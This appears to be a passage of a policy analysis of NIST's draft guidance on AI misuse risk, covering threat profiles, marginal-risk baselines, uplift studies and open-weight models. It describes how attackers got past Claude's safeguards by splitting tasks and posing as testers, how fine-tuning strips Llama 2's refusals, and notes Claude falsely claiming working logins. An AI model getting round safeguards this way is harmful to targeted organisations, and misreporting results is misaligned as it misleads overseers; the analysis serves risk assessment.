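NIST still lists seven challenges in the second draft but is slightly more pessimistic about them. It now calls the available approaches "still nascent" and safeguards "often brittle". It also adds the computing power used to run a model to the factors that can improve its performance; the first draft mentioned only the computing power used to build it. This matters for forecasting because users can make a model more capable after its release by giving it more time to work on a problem.

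NIST also reverses the order of the work. In the first draft, developers listed threats first and estimated the model's abilities last. Now they predict the abilities, base the threat profiles on them and then assess the risk of each threat. This saves effort on threats the model couldn't assist, but developers may overlook an ability because they haven't yet thought of the crime that would make it dangerous.

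Suppose a company planning a new language model wants to know whether the model would help criminals with large-scale phishing, sending deceptive messages to steal money or passwords.

To predict a new model's abilities (Practice 1.1), the company starts with proxy models, which are models already in use whose abilities are probably similar. NIST recommends giving priority to evidence from models that many people have used and studied. The company would look at how often people have misused these models, how useful they are for potentially harmful tasks and how well their safeguards have worked. Its own previous model and a competitor's would be obvious choices. If security researchers had found criminals using both to write scam messages in several languages, the company should expect the new model to do this at least as well. It should also state how uncertain its predictions are, and it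 could let experts experiment with the new model during training.

Proxy models are least informative about abilities that no existing model has, which are often the abilities that most worry the developer of the most advanced model. The record of misuse is also incomplete, since successful fraudsters try not to be noticed. A proxy model may also have a clean record only because it had strong safeguards.

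**Writing the threat profile (Practice 1.2).** NIST now describes a threat profile as a chain of tasks, and has the developer consider how relevant the model is to each one. For a criminal gang with modest skills, the company might write:

| Task | How much the model would probably help |
|---|---|
| Collect addresses and personal details | Somewhat, if it can search the web |
| Write convincing messages to each person | A great deal |
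| Get the messages past spam filters | Somewhat, by varying the wording |
| Answer victims who reply | A great deal |
| Move and hide the stolen money | Very little |

The table makes forecasting easier because the company no longer has to predict "phishing" as a whole. It can see that the gang still needs someone to launder the money. A government's spies might use the same messages to steal secrets, so they would have no money to launder. NIST notes that one ability can call for several profiles, for example when a criminal organisation and a nation state both automate the search for software flaws.

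To assess the risk under Practice 1.3, the company estimates how likely the harm in each profile is and how bad it would be. NIST gives no formula for combining the two, and the simplest approach is to multiply them. The company also considers the tools criminals already have, how many criminals there are and what they want, and barriers such as spam filters.

Here is how this might work, using invented figures. Suppose 200 gangs fit the profile and each sends 100,000 messages a month. Five in 10,000 recipients fall for the scam and lose $500 each, so a gang takes $25,000 a month. The company predicts that the model would raise the rate to ten in 10,000, which would bring each gang that used it another $25,000 a month. If half the gangs adopted the model, the extra harm would be 100 × $25,000, or $2.5 million a month.

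If the model raises the number of victims only to six in every 10,000, the extra harm falls to $500,000 a month, a fifth of the first estimate. A modest error about how persuasive the messages are changes the result a great deal, and the company also had to guess how many gangs would adopt the model. It should therefore report a range and explain which assumptions matter most. NIST asks developers to recognise such uncertainty when they communicate and use their assessments.

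The records for this practice include a comparison of earlier predictions with the actual impact of proxy models, where that information is available. This is useful because it could show over time whether developers forecast well. It also resembles the learning process that ICLE wants from regulators, except that developers would be the ones learning.

NIST admits in a footnote that the science may not yet allow developers to meet every objective in full, in which case the practices may do little more than help them make progress. NIST thus concedes much of SIIA's point, but it doesn't mark which practices depend on future research. SIIA also wanted NIST to use the word "aspirational" more widely, but NIST replaced it. The first draft called an objective an "aspirational outcome", and NIST now calls it a "target outcome".

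### What the appendices add

Appendix C sets out ways to measure a model's abilities once there is something to test. The simplest is to score its answers to a fixed set of questions. More realistic tests let the model use software tools, work on a computer, talk to people or guide someone through a laboratory procedure. NIST distinguishes tests of a model working alone from uplift studies. For an uplift study, the phishing company could ask two groups of volunteers to write messages, one with the model and one without, and compare how many consenting recipients each group deceives.

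NIST then explains how much a developer can conclude from different tests:

- A test may closely match the real crime, as when a company gives permission for an attack on its own computer system.
- It may be a safe substitute, such as making a harmless biological agent with properties similar to those of a weapon.
- It may cover only one step of the crime.
- It may involve a different task that calls for similar skills.
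- It may be easier than the crime.

The last kind of test is more useful for ruling out a danger than for confirming one. If a model can't find serious flaws in a few lines of code, it probably can't find them in a large program. If it does find them, the developer still doesn't know whether it could attack a real company. The same is true of tests that cover a single step. A model that can't write a believable message won't run a phishing campaign, but one that writes good messages may still fail at the other steps. Even though the methods are immature, these tests let a developer dismiss some threats cheaply and save the expensive studies for the others.

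Appendix D applies the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse, and Appendix E applies them to cyber misuse. Appendix D partly addresses the AI Alliance's complaint about threat profiles. In it, NIST suggests separating governments from other attackers and gives three examples of non-government attackers: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. For each, the developer can consider scientific skills, available time, access to materials and ability to use the model. The scenarios include releasing a known agent that could start a pandemic, attacking a crowded place with a chemical, and designing a new agent.

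A developer would need this detail mainly for a model that might extend what malicious people can do with chemical and biological agents. For other models, NIST says a comparison with proxy models will usually be enough. It also expects government agencies to supply threat profiles and information about attackers, which would partly address the shortage of expertise. It suggests that developers may also consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise, although accidents are outside the scope of the main document.

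### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that attackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It believed that the attackers worked for the Chinese state. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made only a few important decisions in each operation. According to Anthropic, the attackers got past Claude's safeguards by dividing the operation into small tasks that looked harmless and by pretending to work for a cybersecurity firm that was testing its clients' defences. Anthropic also reported that Claude made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work.

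Both drafts cover cyber attacks, and NIST also mentions nation states as possible attackers in the second. A developer who followed either draft would probably have written a profile for state hackers. But cyber attacks are such a broad category that including them takes little foresight.

It was harder to predict that an AI agent would carry out most of the steps itself. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2024) came close to predicting this in its comments of September 2024, fourteen months before Anthropic's report. It expected many of the most significant threats to come from agents, and warned that agents could "execute multi-step attack chains without human intervention". It criticised the first draft for concentrating on individual models, and asked developers to write scenarios for agents and release test environments where outside researchers could study them.

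In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended assessing a model's abilities both alone and with tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out longer tasks. Schuett and colleagues warned that misuse of an agent might not be obvious from its outputs, and suggested that developers also monitor how its actions affect its surroundings.

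These warnings are some evidence that experts could foresee the form of the attack, but they don't prove that experts can do so regularly. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy also asked for scenarios about influence operations and autonomous weapons, and anyone who gives enough warnings will get some right. The center's description also went a little further than what happened, since people still chose the targets and approved the main steps.

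NIST covers part of this in the second draft. It recommends using scaffolding to get a model's best performance in tests, and Appendix C includes systems that complete a task on their own. But the main text doesn't mention AI agents, and the advice on proxy models doesn't include considering what a planned model could do with tools.

The attackers' tricks were easier to foresee. NIST warns in the second draft that models will often comply with a harmful request if someone rephrases it. It also suggests dividing a complex task into pieces when a red team has less time or expertise than a real attacker. A red team that followed this advice might have tried much the same approach as the spies.

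How much of the work Claude would do was much harder to predict. An agent that does a fifth of a hacker's work is a convenience, while one that does nine-tenths lets a small team attack many organisations at once. The size of the risk in Practice 1.3 depends on this share, which a list of threats doesn't include. A developer could have estimated it by running whole simulated attacks with the best available tools, but only after building the model. Even then, a good result in one attempt might not carry over to the next, as Claude's invented login details show.

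Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring its own service, and then banned the accounts. Developers can't count on discovering every campaign this way, and a developer that had published its model's weights would have had no usage logs. Still, the campaign is now evidence about a proxy model, and under Practice 1.1 any company planning a similar agent should take it into account.

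## Marginal risk and the baseline it is measured against

Marginal risk is the misuse risk that a model adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already make possible. To assess it, a developer has to work out what a criminal could do with the model and what they could do without it. If a chatbot explains a lock-picking technique that anyone can learn from an online video, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if some burglars learned the technique from the chatbot.

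NIST gives no formula for marginal risk, but one follows from its definition of misuse risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its size. Multiply the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm that a success does. Do this once for a world with the model and once for a world without it, and subtract:

marginal risk = (attempts × chance of success × harm, with the model) − (attempts × chance of success × harm, without it)

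In the second draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST says a model might increase the number of people who attempt such misuse, their success rate or the impact.

Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, and each success costs the victims $1 million. If 2% of attempts succeed without the model and 3% succeed with it, the number of successful frauds rises from 20 to 30 a year. The marginal risk is the additional ten frauds, or $10 million a year.

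The absolute risk is all 30 frauds. A developer that reported $30 million would attribute to its model 20 frauds that would have happened without it.

Residual risk is what remains after the developer has added safeguards. If refusals and monitoring hold the success rate to 2.4%, there are 24 frauds a year, of which the safeguarded model adds four. A developer can state residual risk as 24 frauds or as four, so it needs to say which it means.

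Marginal risk measures only the harm a model adds. A cost-benefit test weighs that harm against the model's benefits to decide whether it is worth accepting. If the model also saves hospitals $50 million a year, many people would accept $10 million in extra fraud, though the victims might not.

The example assumes a fixed number of attempts, which is often wrong. If the model makes fraud look easy and people make another 200 attempts, 36 of the 1,200 attempts succeed, and the marginal risk rises from ten frauds to 16. Marginal risk can also be negative. If banks use the model to spot fraud and the success rate of the original 1,000 attempts falls to 1.5%, there are five fewer frauds a year than without the model.

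### Where the idea came from

The debate about marginal risk in AI grew out of the argument over open weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, describes a policy brief in which Bommasani, Kapoor and others proposed judging open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies". A model's marginal risk can differ greatly depending on which of these two baselines is used.

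Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed the idea into a method, which they based on threat modelling in computer security. The 25 authors are mostly academics, but they include staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company, which all have an interest in open models. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
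2. Assess the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or laws against distributing CSAM.
4. Present evidence of what open models add, given those risks and defences.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to the subtraction in the formula. Step 5 accounts for how defenders react. In the fraud example, banks might respond to the extra losses with stricter checks, and the success rate might settle at 2.2% instead of 3%.

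Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They conclude that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk to society, but they don't say the studies were wrong.

They then worked through two cases themselves and got opposite results. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities. Attackers had long had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. They judged the marginal risk considerable for digitally altered NCII. People had used Photoshop for this for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models made it much easier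 for people with no expertise to produce such images of a specific person, and many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone.

Kapoor and colleagues base their cyber result partly on the explicit assumption that better models won't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That was reasonable in February 2024, but it is less safe now that Anthropic has reported a spying campaign in which its model carried out most of the operation, although that model was closed and the cyber result concerns open ones.

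The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) officially endorsed the idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report published on 30 July 2024, four days after NIST's first draft. Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, quotes the report at length. NTIA recommended a "marginal risk and benefit analysis framework", which assesses the risks and benefits that open weights add beyond those of closed models or other technologies. It wanted to avoid restrictions on open models that were "unduly stricter than alternative systems that pose a similar balance of benefits and risks". It concluded that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

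NTIA and NIST were answering different questions. The president had asked NTIA about policy on open weights, so it mainly compared open models with closed ones. NIST was advising developers, many of whom will never publish their weights. They need to know what happens if they release the model at all, which they can't learn by comparing an open release with a closed one.

### What the first draft lacked, according to the letters

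In Practice 1.2 of the first draft, NIST already describes something close to marginal risk without using the term. It suggests that the developer estimate how much the model would help someone increase the scale of a malicious activity, lower its cost or make it more effective, compared with "alternative resources that are available to that actor", such as other models and digital tools.

This comparison would also have affected the decision to release a model, but only indirectly, because the practices on deployment do not mention alternatives. Under Practice 2.1, the developer bases its risk thresholds on the impact assessments from Practice 1.2, and under Practice 5.3, it checks a planned release against those thresholds.

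Jung doesn't mention Practice 1.2. He credits NIST with "quasi-marginal-risk-analysis" in Practices 1.3 and 4.1, where the developer compares its model with existing ones. But that comparison is meant to estimate what the new model can do, and marginal-risk analysis can lead to the opposite conclusion from the same result. Suppose a new model is exactly as good at hacking as an older, dangerous one. Under Practice 4.1 the developer would infer that its model is dangerous too, while a developer interested in marginal risk might infer that its model adds no risk, because hackers can already use the old one.

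Jung mainly wants NIST to weigh benefits as NTIA did. He would like separate guidance for open and closed models, with NTIA's framework explained and applied in the open version. At the least, he wants NIST to say which practices apply to which developers. In Practice 2.1, NIST tells developers to "weigh potential benefits against the misuse risks" when they set thresholds, and to revise the thresholds if the expected benefits grow, so Jung is wrong to claim that NIST mentions weighing benefits only once, in a note on the last page of the first draft. His criticism is stronger for the deployment practices, where NIST discusses how wider access increases risk but doesn't mention its benefits.

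The AI Alliance asks NIST to align the guidance explicitly with NTIA's standard. It objects that the guidance tells developers to add safeguards without regard to benefits or marginal risk. The practice it cites is headed "Implement safeguards proportionate to the model's misuse risk", which answers part of the complaint. But safeguards proportionate to all 30 frauds in the example would be heavier than those proportionate to the ten the model adds, and NIST didn't say which it meant.

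The Alliance also describes a "growing consensus" for using marginal risk. Its evidence includes NTIA, the Columbia proceedings and the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum, an industry body, recommended considering marginal risk "in many cases" when an evaluation is meant to measure risk directly. This is weaker evidence of consensus than it appears, because the proceedings summarise the work of Bommasani, Kapoor and their co-authors on this point.

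The Alliance cites innovation, consumer choice and a possible $10 trillion increase in global output as benefits. It adds that a guide concerned mainly with risk would discourage responsible developers and leave the field to less careful ones. The benefits it cites are mostly those of AI as a whole, but a developer deciding about one model needs to know the benefits of that model. If a new model only does what three available models already do, its marginal benefit is small for the same reason its marginal risk is. Comparing marginal harm with total benefit will favour release almost every time.

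Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy makes the most specific request, which is unsurprising, since Kapoor and another author of the 2024 paper signed its letter. It wants NIST to rebuild Objective 5, on deployment, around the marginal risk of deploying a model or releasing its weights. It also recommends that developers:

- find ways to quantify marginal risk, so that they can concentrate on cases where it is "demonstrably high";
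- work out how to compare a model with methods that don't involve AI;
- consider alternatives to delaying a release when the marginal risk is low, such as helping the places where an attack would land to defend themselves.

The Princeton center didn't ask NIST to weigh benefits. Kapoor and colleagues had explained that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, partly because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. So commenters who all called for "marginal risk" were asking for different things. The center wanted a better measure of harm, while TechFreedom and the AI Alliance also wanted NIST to weigh benefits against that harm.

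Writing for SIIA, Abbate and Lekas instead suggest using a marginal risk framework to distinguish widely open models from more controlled ones. This would not necessarily help open developers. For non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), the marginal risk of open models was found to be considerable, partly because people can easily get around their guardrails. Guidance tailored to that finding would be stricter for open models than for closed ones.

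### Choosing the baseline

The marginal risk a developer calculates depends on the baseline it subtracts. The table below continues the invented example, in which 3% of the 1,000 attempts succeed with the new model. Each row uses a different baseline.

| Baseline | Chance of success without the new model | Frauds the new model adds per year |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary software | 2% | 10 |
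| The same model behind an API, with safeguards | 2.4% | 6 |
| The best open-weight model already available | 2.8% | 2 |
| A rival's equally good model, not yet released | 3% | 0 |

Princeton's center would include both released models and existing technology, such as search engines and Wikipedia, in the baseline. In the example, the marginal risk would then be two frauds, because a sensible fraudster would use the best tool available. The center adds that people can make an existing model much more effective by building it into an agent or giving it more computing power. A fair baseline is therefore the existing model at its best, which may be better than it was at release. The same improvements would also help the new model, so a developer should make them to both.

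A company deciding whether to publish weights or offer only an API has reason to use the API as its baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow such hypothetical baselines but warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. If users can easily get past the API's safeguards, the success rate with the API is closer to 3% than to 2.4%, and publishing the weights adds fewer frauds than the table shows.

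Rivals' unreleased models are a bad baseline for measuring marginal risk. Suppose two companies are about to release equally capable models, and each assumes that the other will release. Both report a marginal risk of zero and both release. Fraud then rises from 28 cases a year, which the best available open-weight model already allows, to 30. Even if a company is right that its rival will release next month, releasing first adds a month of extra fraud.

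Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is a real example of how much the choice of baseline matters. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk when they compared open image generators with Photoshop and older face-swapping programs. They also wrote that people would go on misusing models already released, whatever safeguards later ones had. The next open generator might add very little risk compared with those models. A developer could then argue that it does not need safeguards against a harm that is already widespread, even though the people depicted would still be harmed.

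### A baseline that keeps rising

Princeton's center recommends regularly updating assessments of marginal risk as developers openly release more capable models. Updates are necessary because an assessment against last year's tools would overstate what a new model adds. But updating the baseline also means that small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any developer reporting it.

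Suppose ten models appear one after another, and each raises the success rate of the fraud by one percentage point, so that the rate goes from 2% to 12% overall. Each developer compares its model with the one before and correctly reports ten extra frauds a year. By the end there are 120 frauds a year instead of 20. If every developer had set its threshold at 15 extra frauds, all ten models would have passed.

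The small number is still the right one for a single developer, because withholding the tenth model would prevent ten frauds a year while the other nine models remained in use. If the weights of those nine are public, nobody can recall them. But NIST writes for all ten developers, and its advice will affect the total even if each developer follows it separately. NIST therefore has a reason to consider the hundred extra frauds, a total for which no individual developer is accountable.

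One remedy is to measure marginal risk against two baselines, the best tools available today and the tools available at some fixed date. The tenth developer would then report ten extra frauds since the previous model and a hundred since the series began. It could fairly say it isn't responsible for most of the hundred, but the government and the banks would at least see the trend.

The total might also never reach a hundred. Defences would probably improve over a period long enough for ten releases, as Kapoor and colleagues anticipate in their fifth step, and some of the models would help the defenders. How far this offsets the increase depends on the harm. A bank can change its checks within weeks, but a country can't stockpile a vaccine against a virus nobody has seen.

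### Small additions to very large harms

A small change in probability can still be a serious marginal risk, because the formula multiplies the change by the harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten groups a year try to start a pandemic that would kill a million people, and that a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02%. The model adds 10 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. Most people would consider that unacceptable for a piece of software, even though the groups would almost certainly fail with or without it.

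In the second draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST treats the severity of the potential harm and the "counterfactual effect", the increase over what people can already do, as separate factors in choosing which scenarios to study closely. It notes that the effect varies with the attacker. Someone who already has a professional laboratory and the skill to make a known pathogen may gain little from a model, while a beginner may gain a lot. An average over all attackers could hide this difference.

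NIST also suggests in Practice 5.3 that developers consider a larger margin of safety for risks that are more severe or less certain. This is a sensible answer to the pandemic example, but NIST doesn't say how large the margin should be.

### Measuring the difference

An uplift study is the most direct way to measure what a model adds, and its control group is the baseline. If the control group may use the internet, the study measures what the model adds to the internet, but not what it adds to other chatbots.

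According to Kapoor and colleagues, two early studies of biological misuse, both from 2024, found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. One was by Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, and the other by Patwardhan and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues add that information may not be the main obstacle, and that intervening at a later stage of an attack might be more effective. NIST cites the RAND report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, next to its advice to assess marginal risk against a baseline.

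These results deserve limited weight. Developers have long since replaced the models tested, and an increase that isn't statistically significant may still be real. A study of access to information also can't show whether a model would help someone whose cell cultures keep dying in the laboratory.

NIST describes three kinds of uplift study for chemical and biological risks. Some test computer-based tasks, some follow the whole path from idea to release without any physical work, and some have people carry out procedures in a laboratory. The laboratory studies are the most comprehensive and also need the most resources. Participants might receive only a goal, or they might receive a protocol with deliberate errors to find and fix. NIST also recommends that researchers:

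- match the participants' expertise to that of the attackers in the threat profile;
- test the participants' skills at the start instead of relying on what they say about themselves;
- stop the two groups from sharing information;
- look closely at the best performers, because a few very successful people may matter more than a modest average.

NIST says the sample should be large enough "to rule out concerning effect sizes", which is very demanding when success is rare. If 150 volunteers were split evenly, and the true success rates were 2% without the model and 3% with it, researchers could expect one or two successes in the control group and two or three in the other. That difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold, they would need about 3,800 people in each group. Even if all 75 people with the model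 failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%.

Researchers can learn more from a small study by measuring something that happens more often. NIST suggests recording speed and confidence as well as success, and a study can test single steps of a task. But reliably detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60% on one step would still take nearly 400 people in each group, and the researchers would then have to estimate its effect on the whole attack. No feasible study would directly detect the change in the earlier pandemic example, where the chance rises by a hundredth of a percentage point.

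The real-world baseline is also hard to estimate because, as NIST acknowledges, there is little historical data on chemical and biological attacks. Even a developer that knows its model well may have only a vague idea of how much risk would exist without it.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to do when nobody can measure marginal risk. Princeton's center proposes that developers concentrate on cases where it is "demonstrably high", which would give unmeasured risks little attention, while NIST suggests leaving a larger margin for uncertain risks, which would count them against release. NTIA's finding that the evidence was insufficient either way doesn't settle which approach is right. The case for caution is stronger for pandemics than for fraud.

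### The wording of the second draft

NIST gave marginal risk a prominent place in the second draft. The scope section now says the document applies to the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces (i.e., the marginal risk)". In Practice 1.3, the developer considers the tools malicious people already have, including existing models, and assesses the model's marginal risk "relative to that baseline". Notes to both passages cite Kapoor and colleagues, and the scope note also cites NTIA's report. In its announcement, NIST says it "further clarified" the importance of marginal risk, which suggests it thought the idea was already in the first draft.

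Practice 1.3 partly settles the baseline by limiting it to tools "already available to threat actors". A rival's unreleased model presumably doesn't count, and a closed model should count only to the extent that threat actors can get it to help them. NIST also tells developers to update their estimates if changes in the wider world make people more or less vulnerable. But it doesn't propose a fixed starting point, so a series of small increases in risk could each pass even if they add up to a large one.

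The glossary also has no entry for marginal risk, though it has entries for misuse risk and proxy models. NIST doesn't say how large an increase in risk has to be before it matters, or whether developers should add up the effects of their own successive models. In Practice 5.2, developers assess the "residual risk" after safeguards. NIST doesn't say there whether this means all the remaining risk or only the part the model adds, but the scope section implies the latter.

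Taken literally, the scope sentence would also exempt a developer whose model adds nothing to what is already available, however dangerous the model is. But to claim this exemption, the developer would first have to show that its model adds nothing, which would require carrying out most of Objective 1.

Commenters who wanted NIST to weigh benefits got less of what they asked for than those who wanted it to consider marginal risk. NIST removed the first draft's explicit advice to weigh a model's potential benefits against its misuse risks. In Practice 2.1 of the second draft, NIST advises developers to consider the costs and benefits of their planned mitigations, and mentions in passing that higher expected benefits may change how much risk an organisation tolerates. When developers evaluate a restriction, they can still count the research it would prevent as a cost. NTIA's framework instead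 starts with the model and what people would gain from having it.

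## What the guidance asks of open-weight developers

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, cut off those who misuse it or keep its safeguards in place.

A downloaded model runs on the user's computer and normally sends nothing to the developer. The developer could add software that reports on users, but users could delete it, and Mozilla says people would probably consider such data collection a violation of privacy. The developer can remove the model's files from its website, but anyone who already has them can keep using and sharing them. The developer also can't choose who uses the model. Schuett and colleagues give the examples of terrorists and authoritarian governments, whom a company with an API could at least try to exclude.

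Safeguards are also much weaker once the weights are public. Some of an API's safeguards are separate programs that check questions and answers, and someone running a downloaded model can leave them out. Refusal training is part of the weights, but users can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen et al., 2023) describes doing this to Meta's Llama 2 chat models with one graphics processor and less than $200. Afterwards, the largest model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two tests.

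Schuett and colleagues cite this result, along with a study in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove protections from GPT-4, a closed model. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't guarantee that safeguards will hold. But OpenAI can inspect the examples that customers upload and can close the service, and Meta can't do either for Llama 2.

### Where the first draft depends on control

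Several practices in the first draft are easy for a company that offers its model through an API but difficult or meaningless for a developer that has published its model's weights.

| Practice | What NIST suggests | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 to 3.3 | Assess the risk of theft, secure the model, and hold back development until security is adequate | There is nothing left to steal |
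| 5.1 | Work out what access malicious people would gain from a planned release | Possible before release |
| 5.3 | Modify, delay or cancel a release that is too risky, and consider a margin of safety | Possible before release, too late afterwards |
| 6.1 | Monitor APIs, websites and other channels for misuse | Possible only on services the developer or a partner runs |
| 6.2 | Plan responses to misuse, such as restricting access or strengthening safeguards | Impossible for copies already downloaded |

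NIST had already made some allowance for open-weight developers. Objective 3 applies only "where doing so is necessary to manage misuse risk", so a developer that intends to publish its weights could reasonably conclude that most of the objective's advice on theft is irrelevant. Practice 6.1 begins "Where possible". Under recommendation 6.1.6, developers whose models people can run independently should consider other ways to look for patterns of misuse. Under 6.2.3, a developer that can't reduce access should plan how incidents will influence its later models and releases.

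These allowances excuse open developers from some impossible tasks but give them little to do instead. In 6.1.6, NIST names no alternative way to monitor misuse. Learning from incidents, as in 6.2.3, may improve the next model, but it doesn't help people criminals are harming with the current one.

The practices on deployment cover open weights more directly. In Practice 5.1, NIST distinguishes between using a model through an API, fine-tuning it through an API and having its weights, and warns that sharing weights can severely restrict monitoring and response. Practice 5.3 includes a margin of safety because people keep finding new ways to misuse a model and get around its safeguards. A company that offers its model only through an API can correct some of these problems as they appear. An open-weight developer should usually leave a larger margin, because it has to cover everything that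 people will discover for as long as the model is useful to criminals.

The table of example safeguards in Appendix B includes "Ensure the level of access to the model's weights is appropriate". In that row, NIST tells developers to consider when to make weights widely available and notes that they will have very few options for reversing the decision. Keeping weights private thus counts as a safeguard, but the table does not show how publishing them might improve safety.

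### What supporters of open models objected to

The letters make three complaints that need different remedies. Some practices are impossible for open models, so NIST would have to replace them. Others are possible but cost too much for small developers, so NIST could ask less of those developers. Some of the wording also implies that models should stay closed, which NIST could fix by editing it.

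According to the AI Alliance, NIST wants developers to be able to rescind access, monitor use and moderate a model's behaviour after deployment, which is impossible with open models. The group calls this expectation inconsistent with "the very nature of open foundation models", whose value comes partly from the absence of central control. Mozilla goes further and describes Objectives 3, 5 and 6 as "fundamentally misaligned" with open-source AI.

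Both are largely right about Objective 6, although neither discusses the allowances in 6.1.6 and 6.2.3. Their case is weaker for Objective 5, because a developer has full control of its model until it publishes the weights, and can test the model, add safeguards or delay release. The AI Alliance accepts much of this and wants NIST to recommend that open developers red-team their models and fine-tune them for safety before release, and provide guides and safety tools for those who adapt them.

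Mozilla objects that collaborative projects may have no clear moment of deployment. Contributors may publish weights throughout development, and the people who later run the model may have no connection with those who built it. NIST, however, defines deployment to include any step that widens access to a model, so each upload would count. A project that uploads new versions weekly could save its most thorough tests for versions that are much more capable than the last. It's harder to say who should decide how much risk is acceptable when a project has no management, and Mozilla reasonably asks for guidance on this.

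Mozilla suggests defining misuse as a violation of a model's licence or terms of service, because open communities may disagree about which uses are acceptable. But it also points NIST to the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, under which people may use a system for any purpose. Using a model with such a licence to write scam letters wouldn't violate its terms, so it wouldn't count as misuse under Mozilla's definition.

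The complaint about cost comes mainly from Mozilla. It says large companies are better placed to follow the practices than nonprofits, university laboratories, community projects and new firms, and it asks for tiers based on a project's size or impact. As an example, it says a small developer can't estimate its model's abilities from tests of similar models, called proxy models, if the companies that ran those tests keep the results private. Mozilla therefore wants NIST to recommend more firmly that developers share these results.

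The AI Alliance also worries about small firms, but mostly because different governments may give them conflicting rules. That concern is a reason to coordinate the guidance with other frameworks, but coordination wouldn't make any of NIST's practices cheaper to follow.

A developer's size has little to do with whether it publishes weights. Meta has published weights and can afford a red team, while a new company with a closed model may not be able to afford one. Tiers based on size would help small developers of both open and closed models, but they would also lower expectations for a small group that had built a dangerous model. Mozilla acknowledges that tiers may add risk but argues that alienating small projects would be worse.

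Schuett and colleagues would divide developers differently, by the computing power used to train their models. They would ask the most of developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, the figure used in the executive order, and let others follow lighter versions of the practices. Training on that scale is far beyond the means of a volunteer project, so most small developers could follow the lighter versions whether their models were open or closed. Schuett and colleagues admit that computing power is an imperfect guide to a model's abilities.

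They also point out that developers may not know whether the guidance applies to them. They estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that met the technical parts of the definition, such as size and training method. They thought that few of these, if any, posed serious risks at the time, but feared that some companies would be overly cautious. A small developer might pay for tests only to learn that it could have ignored the guidance. Mozilla asks whether people who run four open models together, each with four billion parameters, have one dual-use model, which neither draft makes clear.

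The AI Alliance objects most clearly to the guidance's wording. It says Objective 3 should not "inadvertently imply that models should be closed", and wants NIST to say that confidentiality matters only for proprietary models at serious risk of theft. It also reads Objective 6 as discouraging broad distribution of weights. Mozilla similarly argues that secrecy shouldn't be the default way to reduce risk.

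NIST never tells developers to keep their weights private, but the complaint has some merit because the guidance repeatedly mentions what developers lose by publishing weights and rarely mentions the benefits.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce fears that the guidance could stifle businesses' access to the best open models, but it doesn't identify a practice or phrase that would have this effect. It asks NIST to compare the guidance systematically with the NTIA report on open weights.

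Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which mainly wants release decisions to depend on marginal risk, makes none of these three complaints. It does acknowledge that open weights limit one defense. If developers gave social media platforms a tool for detecting watermarked AI text, the platforms could catch some bots, but more sophisticated groups could avoid the watermark by using an open model.

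### Why the same rule weighs more on open weights

The AI Alliance asks for "neutral frameworks" that don't single out one type of model. The main objection is that a neutral rule can still be harder on open developers. Suppose NIST advised every developer to keep misuse below the same limit. A company with an API could do this with monitoring, bans and filters, while an open developer would have to rely on what it did before release. The open developer would therefore reach the limit with a less capable model.

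On this view, the extra burden is fair because the developer chose to release the model in a way that prevents it from monitoring or recalling the model, and that inability is part of the risk of the release. Regulators treat medicines in much the same way. A company that wants to sell a drug without a prescription has to show that people can use it safely without a doctor's supervision, and the lack of supervision doesn't exempt the company from this requirement.

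The difference can be large even when two developers make the same mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that a developer has badly underestimated its model, and that if it has, criminals would do an extra $10 million of damage a month. A company with an API notices after two months and stops the misuse. The expected damage is 5% × 2 × $10 million, or $1 million.

If the weights are public, the damage continues until criminals could do just as well with another model. If that takes two years, the expected damage is 5% × 24 months × $10 million a month, or $12 million. The real difference might be smaller, since companies with APIs don't notice all misuse and can't always stop what they notice.

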